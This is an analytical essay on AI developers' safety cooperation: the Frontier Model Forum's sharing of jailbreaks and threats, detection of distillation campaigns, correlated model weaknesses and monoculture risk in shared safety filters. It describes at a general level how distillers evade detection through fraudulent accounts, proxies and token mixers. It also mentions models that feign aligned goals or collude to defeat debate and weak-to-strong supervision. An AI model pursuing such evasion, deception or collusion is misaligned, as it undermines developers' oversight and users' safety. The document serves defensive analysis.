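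The industry's best argument is that federal rules don't exist yet. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane: "It’s better to try to work together to prioritize safety". Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do this and would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risk, including the FRONTIER Act, or "[w]hatever we can get through". President Trump had just dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax", and Congress was unlikely to pass anything before the end of the year. If the companies had waited for Congress, they would have had no common standards in the meantime.

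Lehane also pointed to airlines, which cooperate on safety while competing for passengers. The comparison supports sharing information about safety failures, but it offers weaker support for the Standards Authority, because American airlines cooperate under a federal agency that can ground them.

An industry body could fill the gap for now, but it could also prolong the gap if lawmakers treated it as a substitute for a law. 李 quotes a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that new organisations of this kind solve much, since companies and policymakers sometimes create them to respond to public worry. The founders could weaken that suspicion by committing now to hand over their tests and auditor rules when Congress creates a regulator.

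### Which objections apply to shared tools

Most of these objections concern power over competitors, which a shared tool doesn't have to give its developer. Nobody has to pass a test to download gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI can't use it to stop a rival from releasing a model. Users should still check the tool for errors and blind spots, but they don't need a public regulator to run it for them.

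A shared service gives its operator more control. Google could limit a rival's use of the SynthID detector or put its own products first, so other companies have good reason to want access terms that Google can't change alone. The EU's marking code partly addresses this by opening any detector shared by a group of signatories to the other signatories, without putting a government in charge of the software.

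Formats usually start to cause trouble when someone attaches a consequence to them. Any camera maker can use C2PA to sign a photograph, but if newsrooms accept only signatures from an approved list, whoever keeps the list can shut a new camera maker out of the news business. That maker needs published criteria and a right of appeal.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks could change in the same way. As long as companies use it only to warn one another, a rival can ignore a score it disagrees with. If the Standards Authority or a federal regulator ordered companies to withdraw any model with a level 4 jailbreak, scores on the scale would determine which companies could stay in business. Anthropic could still help improve the scale, but it should not have the final say over what counts as level 4.

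## Whether one developer's findings protect another

Suppose OpenAI learns of a serious jailbreak and warns Anthropic. The warning helps only if Claude has the same weakness, or if the person behind the jailbreak is likely to attack Claude too. In the earlier example of five companies, each had a 0.2 chance of finding a flaw by itself, and sharing raised the chance of protection to 0.67 because every finding applied to every company. If each rival's finding applies to your model only with probability $t$, independently of the others, your chance of protection is

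$$1-(1-0.2)(1-0.2t)^4$$

When $t$ is 0.5, this comes to 0.48. When $t$ is 0.1, it comes to 0.26, which is not much better than working alone. Nobody has published a good estimate of $t$ for AI developers, but the evidence that they share attackers is much stronger than the evidence that they share weaknesses.

### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share information about risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended behaviour, including jailbreaks and data poisoning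 (corrupting the data a model learns from). "Threats" are attempts to manipulate a model or access it without permission, and members can share who is behind them and how they work. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a chemical weapon or acting without human control.

Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. While the Forum was working out the agreement, it tried briefing members on one another's publications. The Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

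According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that are "dual-use", meaning they can serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum says the exchange has supported members' efforts to make their models safer. But the update doesn't give the number of jailbreaks shared, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), four months later, the Forum's executive director referred a House subcommittee to the same update for details.

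The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could still publish how many worked on a second member's model and how quickly that member fixed the problem. Without such figures, outsiders know that members share information through the exchange but not whether it protects anyone.

The exchange also leaves out many developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any start-up or smaller company. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading developers.

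### Distillation campaigns

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the best-documented case of several developers facing the same attackers. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival that distils a model without permission can copy its skills without its safeguards. If the rival then publishes the weights, anyone can use those skills for cyberattacks.

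Developers also have a commercial reason to stop distillation, because the copy competes with the original. This makes distillation a favourable case for pooling findings. If developers struggle to cooperate on it, they will probably find it harder to cooperate on threats that mostly harm people outside their companies.

Three companies disclosed campaigns in February 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one with more than 100,000 prompts, which tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the summary users normally see. Google detected the campaign in real time and didn't name the culprit. In a memo to a congressional committee on the same day, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling American models. OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defences, according to Bloomberg's account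 in the Taipei Times (2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much more detail. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might well exceed, so a per-account limit would have caught little. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

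Anthropic identified the three companies from internet addresses, information attached to their requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors behave the same way on their own platforms. This is the clearest public evidence that one developer's findings have helped another, though only in working out who was responsible. It does not show that the findings helped Anthropic detect a campaign sooner or stop one.

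In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Grok's developer is outside the Forum's exchange, so members may never hear what it knows about these attackers. At the end of September, OpenAI disclosed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning had begun by early July. In February, Google and Anthropic had both described attempts to extract reasoning from their models, so attackers have sought the same thing from all three companies.

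Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were already sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. Their cooperation seems to have stopped well short of a joint defence. According to Just Security, Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed countering it at all. The two accounts are compatible if companies share signs of a distillation campaign and then decide separately how to respond.

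Identifying attackers may not be enough to stop them. Anthropic publicly named Moonshot in February, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has since said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable, which came out in June, to develop its Kimi K3 model.

### Why each company sees only part of a campaign

When someone uses a developer's model directly, the developer can see what they asked, which account and payment method they used, where they connected from and how the account was used over time. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how several kinds of intermediary fragment this information.

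Cloud companies sell access to other developers' models. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer. Anthropic may therefore know little about some of the people using its model.

Services such as OpenRouter, which CNAS calls "token mixers", let programmers reach many companies' models through one connection. These services can send requests under their own credentials, so a developer sees only that a request came from OpenRouter. OpenRouter knows which customer sent the request but has no obligation to tell the developer. A distiller can also split a large job among several models, so none of their developers sees all of it.

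"Transfer stations" resell access to people whom a developer has blocked, often through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The joint advisory adds that distillers deliberately spread their work across providers and use software that switches to another route when one is blocked. If Anthropic bans a group of accounts in the morning, OpenAI may see the same people that afternoon. Developers therefore need to pass on warnings within hours.

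The Forum is well placed to bring some of this evidence together because Amazon, Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and run large cloud services. CNAS wants the Forum to admit SpaceXAI and let token mixers take part in its work on distillation. OpenRouter has a reason to agree to take part, since its business depends on access to these developers' models.

### What companies could match

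CNAS suggests sharing four kinds of indicator. None proves that someone is distilling a model, and distillers can disguise all of them to some extent.

| Indicator | What two companies might both see | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | The same payment card on several accounts | Distillers buy other people's credentials |
| Network origins | Requests from the same internet addresses | Proxies keep changing the address |
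| Behaviour patterns | Groups of accounts that work in step or all switch to a new model on its first day | Ordinary customers' requests hide the pattern |
| Hashed prompts | The same wording, repeated thousands of times | Distillers reword their prompts |

Prompts are the hardest of these to hide, because the model has to receive them to answer. Companies could use hashes to compare prompts without exchanging the text, as they already use hashes to find known images of child abuse. CNAS's template is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which companies share hashes of terrorist content so that each can quickly remove its own copies.

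An ordinary hash of a prompt changes completely if a distiller changes one word. Companies could instead hash every run of five consecutive words. A 20-word prompt contains 16 such runs, and changing a word in the middle affects only five of them, so the old and new prompts would still share 11 hashes.

A hash match is weaker evidence of distillation than of terrorist content. A copy of an execution video is objectionable wherever it appears. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest customers might also do. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, so companies need to share counts as well as hashes.

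Suppose four companies each normally receive 5,000 prompts a day that fit a particular template, with a daily standard deviation of 1,000. Each company sets its alarm at three standard deviations above normal, or 8,000. A distiller then sends an extra 2,000 prompts a day to each company.

| | One company | Four companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Normal daily count | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1,000 | 2,000 |
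| Alarm level | 8,000 | 26,000 |
| Typical count during the campaign | 7,000 | 28,000 |

On a typical day of the campaign, no company's count reaches its own alarm level, but the combined count reaches the combined alarm level. Adding the four companies' counts only doubles the standard deviation, because a busy day at one company often coincides with a quiet day at another. If the counts follow a normal distribution, the combined alarm has an 84% chance of going off each day of the campaign. The chance that at least one of the four separate alarms goes off is 50%, and together they produce about four times as many false alarms as the combined alarm.

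This advantage depends on the companies' ordinary traffic varying independently. A popular online tutorial could send thousands of people to all four chatbots with the same prompt on the same day. If ordinary traffic always rose and fell together, the combined standard deviation would be 4,000 and the alarm would have to be set at 32,000. The companies would then usually miss the campaign, just as each would alone.

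### False matches and privacy

Every technique listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* also has harmless uses. Researchers ask models to explain their reasoning, generate training data and grade other models' answers. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models.

False matches can outnumber real ones because distillers are rare. Suppose 1,000 accounts out of a million belong to distillers, and a shared indicator flags 90% of those accounts and 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 900 distiller accounts and about 5,000 innocent ones. If companies act only when two such indicators match, and their errors are independent, they will catch 810 distiller accounts and wrongly flag about 25 others. But two people who use the same proxy may share both an internet address and a payment account, so the improvement could be much smaller.

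A false match can also be hard for the customer to discover. According to the MeriTalk summary, the September advisory recommends that developers who suspect distillation subtly alter their answers to make them less useful for training. A researcher one company flagged by mistake could therefore get worse answers from several companies without knowing why. It would be safer for each company to treat another's warning as a reason to check its own records before banning anyone or changing their answers.

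Hashing protects privacy less than it might seem. The older, still common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and see which one matches a given hash. Someone with a list of email addresses can do the same. Companies can stop outsiders from doing this by adding a secret key to the calculation, but members who hold the key could still do it.

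The US Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about customers' messages and records, with exceptions that include protecting the provider's own rights or property. CNAS considers it unclear how the Act applies to sharing across the industry, and wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange indicators that don't reveal the content of prompts. CNAS would exclude legitimate users' personal information from this sharing, although a company may not know which users are legitimate until it has compared records with other companies.

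Companies can avoid much of this problem by sharing less at first. In the example above, each company supplies only a hashed template and a daily count. If the combined count sets off the alarm, each can search its own records for the accounts without sending a customer list to a competitor.

### Do models share weaknesses?

Companies targeted by the same attackers can help one another by sharing an internet address or prompt template those attackers use. Sharing a jailbreak helps only if another company's model has a similar weakness. Some attacks work on more than one company's models, but the Forum hasn't published how often this happens among its members.

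Kim, Garg and colleagues provide some indirect evidence in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used three datasets to study how often different models make the same mistake. The first contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard, and the second 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another leaderboard. For the third, they asked 20 models to rate how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs, and compared some of the ratings with their own.

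Two good models often agree because both are right. To avoid counting this as similarity, the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On the second leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. They agreed 60% of the time. On the first leaderboard, which had more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

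Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on the first. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On the second leaderboard, the study's statistical model predicts that two models from different companies will agree on 74% of their shared mistakes if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and on 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. The companies with the best models may therefore have more weaknesses in common than a random group of developers.

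The study doesn't test jailbreaks, though. A model's wrong answer to a chemistry question is weak evidence of whether a clever prompt can get it to help with a weapon. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so two models can choose the same one without sharing a deeper flaw. The newest models in the résumé test came out in 2024, well before Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results make it more plausible that $t$ is well above zero for leading developers, but they don't show whether it is closer to 0.2 or 0.8.

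Findings about dangerous capabilities may carry over from one developer's models to another's more reliably than jailbreaks do. For example, several rival models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. A company that hears about a new capability in a rival's model knows what to test for in its own, even if the rival's safeguards work differently.

When a flaw affects several companies, they also have to coordinate what they say about it. Suppose an outside researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three chatbots and reports it to only one company. If that company fixes its chatbot and immediately publishes the details, attackers can use them against the other two. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue for coordinated disclosure of flaws that affect several providers. A coordinator could send the researcher's report to all three companies and agree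 on a publication date that gives each of them time to respond. The Forum's exchange can do part of this, since a member that received the report could warn the other five, but a start-up outside the Forum with the same flaw might hear nothing until the details became public.

Other flaws are specific to one product. A mistake in how Fable 5 hands biology questions to a weaker model, for example, can't affect a company whose chatbot refuses them.

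Warnings about such flaws still take time to check. If an engineer needs a day to investigate each warning and one in twenty applies, a company spends 20 days for every useful one. A large developer might have enough staff for that, but a company with two safety engineers probably wouldn't. Meserole wants exchanges to concentrate on "signal rather than volume" for a similar reason. The sender can help by including test prompts that the recipient's software can run automatically, so that the recipient can find out in minutes whether a warning applies to its model.

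## Whether common tools fail together

A warning about a jailbreak can protect several companies, but if they all use the same safety classifier, a single jailbreak can get past all their defences. Security researchers call a group of computers that run the same software a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, and have argued about its dangers for more than twenty years.

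### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that the dominance of Microsoft's products had become a security risk. If everyone runs the same operating system, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can break into everyone's computers. Co-author Bruce Schneier has compared the danger to the Irish potato famine. Irish farmers had planted a single variety, which one disease destroyed, while South American farmers grew hundreds.

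But Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, also found problems with the argument for diversity. Running two operating systems takes more money and expertise than running one, and a company may secure both badly. Two systems also provide far less diversity than hundreds would. Worse, an attacker can enter a mixed network through its weakest part.

Fred Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) reports on a workshop about a US Air Force plan to run virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. The experts there expected the plan to prevent attacks that exploit setup mistakes, because specialists could prepare one setup carefully and copy it everywhere, but to magnify attacks on flaws in the software itself. Similarly, a small AI developer that adopts a well-tested classifier avoids its own setup mistakes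 but takes on the classifier's blind spots.

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead but to vary the copies automatically, for example by having each computer arrange a program differently in memory, so that an attack on one copy would often fail on another. AI developers might get some of the same benefit by retraining their own copies of a shared classifier.

A common tool can also do harm when nobody attacks it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study two firms that each want to hire the best candidate. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions that common ranking models meet, the algorithm can be accurate enough that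 each firm prefers it whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for losing a second, separate ranking. Both firms then use it, and on average they hire worse candidates than if it had never existed.

The same thing can happen when AI companies look for flaws. Suppose two companies have the same three suspicious reports, one of which describes a serious flaw. Each has time to investigate one report. They choose in random order, and neither repeats the other's work. Each company's staff rank the serious report first two-thirds of the time, second one-sixth of the time, and third one-sixth of the time. A shared tool ranks it first 76% of the time, second 12% of the time, and third 12% of the time.

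| How the companies choose | Chance that one of them finds the flaw | Each company's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both rely on their own staff | 92% | 46% |
| Both use the shared tool | 88% | 44% |
| One uses the tool, the other its own staff | 94% | 52% with the tool, 42% without |

A company that wants to find the flaw itself should use the tool whatever its rival does. But when both use it, they are more likely to miss the flaw than if neither did. If the tool's first choice is wrong, its second choice is right only half the time, whereas another company's staff would choose correctly three times out of four. The companies do best if only one of them uses the tool.

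The effect may be modest in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that firms' losses are limited in a related model of hiring, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. The argument also assumes that the second company must choose something different from the first. This doesn't apply to filters, because any number of companies can block the same attack.

### Five filters or one

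Suppose an attacker tries the same attack on five companies. Each has its own filter, which stops the attack with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker gets into at least one company is

$$1-0.9^5\approx41\%$$

and the chance of getting into all five is $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. Now suppose the companies pool their efforts on one better filter that stops the attack with probability 0.95. The attacker gets into all five companies 5% of the time and into none of them otherwise.

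| | Five separate filters | One common filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach | 41% | 5% |
| Chance of five breaches | 0.001% | 5% |
| Average number of breaches | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The common filter halves the average number of breaches, but every breach is total. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm.

If the attacker wants instructions for a biological weapon, breaching one chatbot is enough, and breaching four more adds little. A common filter is then far better than five separate ones. It would be slightly better even if it stopped only 60% of attacks, because five separate filters all stop an attack only 59% of the time.

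Some harms grow roughly in proportion to the number of breaches. For example, a fraudster who gets past more companies' filters can send more scam messages. The common filter is better for these harms too, as long as it stops more than 90% of attacks.

Separate filters are better when simultaneous failures do much more damage than the same number of failures spread over time. Suppose the attack hijacks AI agents that process payments, and each company supplies a different group of banks. If one group shuts down its agents, customers can use the other banks, but if all five do, shops may be unable to take payments at all. With separate filters, the expected damage is about half that of a single breach. With the common filter, it is a twentieth of the damage from all five companies being breached at once. Separate filters are therefore better if breaching all five at once does more than ten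 times as much damage as breaching one.

The common filter's 95% may also be hard to maintain. Bypassing it would be more useful to an attacker than bypassing any one company's filter, so attackers would try harder to find a way, and if they obtained a copy, they could test attacks on it unseen. On the other hand, the filter's maintainers would need to fix each flaw only once.

### Counting the attacks needed

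The Air Force workshop found that nobody had a principled way to measure diversity in software. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for AI models. Systemic Adversarial Robustness is the smallest number of different malicious inputs that will break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models:

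$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac{k}{M},\qquad |C(x_1)\cup\cdots\cup C(x_k)|\ge(1-\delta)M$$

$M$ is the number of models, and $k$ is the smallest number of inputs, $x_1$ to $x_k$, that can meet the condition on the right. Each input must be a version of a request that the attacker is allowed to try, and $C(x_1)$ is the set of models that $x_1$ breaks. The attacker can leave a share $\delta$ of the models unbroken. If no set of inputs breaks enough models, the score is 1. A low score means a few inputs can break many models.

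Suppose an attacker wants to break nine models out of ten, so $\delta$ is 0.1. One input breaks models 1 to 5, a second breaks models 4 to 7, and a third breaks models 8 and 9. Together they break models 1 to 9. If no two inputs can break nine models, the score is three inputs divided by ten models, or 0.3. It would be 0.1 if one input broke nine models, and 0.9 if every input broke only one.

Ordinary success rates may not show whether models fail on the same inputs. Suppose a tester tries the same ten inputs on two groups of ten models. In the first group, each input breaks a different model. In the second, one input breaks all ten models and the other nine inputs break none. In both groups, 10% of the attempts succeed, but an attacker who wants to break nine models needs nine inputs for the first group and only one for the second.

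Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first built three groups of 20 models that recognise handwritten digits. The models in the least diverse group differed only in their random starting values. Those in the second group also differed in their training, and those in the most diverse group differed in their design as well. All three groups averaged between 98.0% and 99.2% accuracy, but the most diverse group scored by far the highest when attackers could make only small changes to the images, and it still scored highest when they could make larger ones.

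The researchers then trained the 20 most diverse models on 240,000 images labelled by a single "teacher" model, a form of distillation. They tested the models on 1,000 images during training. Attackers needed substantially fewer inputs to break 85% of the group, although the average model was no easier to break than before. The models had developed shared weaknesses despite their different designs.

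For language models, the researchers used two groups. One had six models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the other was more varied, with eight models from five developers. They trained both groups on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table gives averages over 100 harmful requests.

| Group and stage | Inputs needed to break every model | Score for breaking every model | Score for breaking half |
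|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, original | 3.26 | 0.543 | 0.203 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 3.07 | 0.512 | 0.202 |
| After Claude Opus outputs | 1.73 | 0.288 | 0.168 |
| Eight models, original | 5.41 | 0.676 | 0.255 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 4.07 | 0.509 | 0.186 |
| After Claude Opus outputs | 3.82 | 0.478 | 0.175 |

Distillation lowered every score. Of the two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the drop in the group of eight, and Claude caused most of it in the group of six. In a separate group of ten small models, the score for breaking 85% of them fell by 15.0%, while the average model's resistance to attack fell by 5.3%.

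Shared weaknesses may not explain the whole fall, because the language models also became individually easier to break. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared each group with an earlier version of the same group, not with similar models that had each learned from a different teacher. Such a comparison would help separate the effect of a common teacher from that of further training. The reported scores are also upper estimates, since a search can miss an input that would have broken more models.

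The experiments measured model weaknesses and the effects of distillation, but did not test shared safety classifiers. If five companies ran identical copies of a classifier and had no other defences, any input that got past one copy would get past them all, and the group would score 0.2, the lowest possible. A company that built its own classifier would raise the score only if that classifier failed on different inputs.

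### Separately built systems can fail together too

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea on 27 independently written programs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

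Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained the mathematics. Ghanem applies it to one system that writes code and another that checks it, but it works just as well for two filters. If $b(x)$ and $t(x)$ are the chances that each filter misses an attack $x$, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen attack is

$$P_{\text{both}}=\mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t]+\mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

The covariance between two filters' errors is positive when the attacks that are hard for one are also hard for the other. Suppose 20% of attacks are hard, and each filter misses 40% of those but only 2.5% of the rest. Each filter then stops 90% of all attacks. Both filters miss 3.25% of attacks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The covariance accounts for the difference of 2.25 percentage points.

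Under the same assumption, the chance that at least one of five companies is breached falls from 41% to 28%, because breaches now tend to happen together. The chance that all five are breached rises from 0.001% to about 0.2%. That is still much lower than the common filter's 5%, but 200 times what the companies would expect if they assumed that separate teams make unrelated mistakes.

Ghanem points out that buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. Two AI companies can have different owners, managers and engineers but train their models on much of the same public data. They may also start from the same open model or use the same tests. In one study he cites, nine models wrote about 331,000 programs. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors. Two research teams repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents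 in 2026 and found that the agents' programs often failed together. These results fit Kim and colleagues' finding that different companies' language models often choose the same wrong answer, but none of these studies directly measures how often safety classifiers miss the same attacks.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a similar question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, ten safeguards are no better than one.

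Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The three techniques that need the fewest extra resources to add to current training are training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on an AI system's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail under the same five conditions. The last two could also fail under a sixth, because they involve several AI systems that might collude.

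Other combinations look more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Dung and Mai think this could expose a deceptive model but would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations, has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Together, the two techniques would cover every condition on the list except dangerous generalisation, where a model behaves well in training but badly in new situations.

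Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned about which conditions could defeat each technique but did not measure how often that happens, so two techniques that share a weakness in their analysis might still fail at different times. Their comparison is a good reason to ask how a company's safeguards differ from one another, whoever built them. If five companies each write their own code for the same training method, all five implementations may have the same weakness.

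Companies can make their safeguards more independent by using different methods, such as a list of known image hashes, a text classifier and a probe that reads a model's activations. In Anthropic's tests, a probe made different mistakes from its text classifiers, which is encouraging. Ghanem notes that deliberately different methods can even do better than independent ones, because the covariance between their failures becomes negative if each method is strong where the other is weak.

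### One faulty update

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs on customers' computers and watches for signs of attack. It regularly sends them small files that describe new things to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released one of these files for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file contained a mistake that crashed the computers.

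CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between the official definition of this type of file, which listed 21 fields, and the software, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and all earlier files had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The new file specified something to match in that field, so the software read past the end of its list in memory and crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike had a program that checked files before release, but it was also written to expect 21 values.

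*The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that the update hit 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines did important work. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they don't use the file, as CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains. It took about ten days to bring roughly 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online.

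A mistake like the one behind CrowdStrike's outage could, in a shared safety classifier, stop five companies' chatbots from answering anyone. If the companies had set their chatbots to keep working when the classifier crashed, all five would instead lose its protection. CrowdStrike's outage didn't involve an attacker, so even a classifier that is excellent at stopping attacks can fail this way.

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release updates in stages. It now sends each one to a small group of computers first and moves on to larger groups only if the results look good. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected devices in July 2024 and stopped there, it would have crashed 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million.

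AI companies could do the same with a common classifier by trying each new version on a small share of traffic first. This would quickly catch a crash or a jump in false alarms, but not an attack that the classifier misses. It would also delay the fix for a jailbreak that criminals were already using. In an emergency, companies might reasonably shorten the trial to an hour, but CrowdStrike's experience is a good reason not to skip it.

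### A compromised package

Attackers can also use a shared tool to get into the companies that depend on it. LiteLLM is a software package that lets programmers use many AI companies' models through one interface. Safety tools often depend on common components of this kind, though LiteLLM is not itself a safety tool. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts its downloads at more than 95 million a month.

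On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they contained code to search a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and send them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. By LiteLLM's count, the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, but LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check their systems. On average, people and automated systems download LiteLLM about 88,000 times every 40 minutes, though many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

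The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM used Trivy when preparing new releases, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through it. Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as part of a longer campaign that had already passed through Trivy and the security company Checkmarx. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached telnyx, another popular Python package.

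Security and safety tools are attractive targets because they often need privileged access. An evaluation harness, for example, may hold the keys to a company's unreleased models. If several companies used the same harness and automatically installed its latest version, one stolen password could give an attacker access to all their unreleased models.

Programmers who had "pinned" LiteLLM, or set their computers to install a particular version, avoided the altered versions. So did customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation, which pins its components. Others who hadn't chosen LiteLLM got an altered version because another AI tool installed it.

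Pinning is harder for a safety classifier, which needs frequent updates to keep up with new jailbreaks. A company could pin the program and update only the lists and policies it reads, which attackers would find harder to use to steal passwords. But the file that caused the CrowdStrike outage also contained only data, so companies should test those updates in stages too.

### A private filter behind a common one

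Companies can use both a common filter and their own. Suppose all five companies use the common filter, which stops 95% of attacks, and each adds a private filter behind it. A private filter might stop 90% of attacks if used alone, but the attacks that reach it have already got past the common filter and are probably harder to stop than average. Suppose each private filter stops only half of them, independently of the others.

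| | Five separate filters, with some hard attacks | Common filter only | Common filter, then private filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach | 28% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Chance of five breaches | 0.2% | 5% | 0.16% |
| Average number of breaches | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Even fairly weak private filters cut the chance of a total failure by a factor of 32. They do little to stop an attacker who needs only one breach, and improving the common filter helps much more in that case.

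Schneier uses the Storm worm to show how local differences limit the damage from a shared weakness. The worm infected between one and ten million of the more than a billion computers it could have infected. Many computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs or settings, and some had newer updates.

Each private filter needs computing power and staff, and it will block some harmless requests that the common filter allowed. A small developer might be able to afford only the common filter and would remain exposed when it failed. That developer's realistic alternative to the common filter may be a worse one or none at all.

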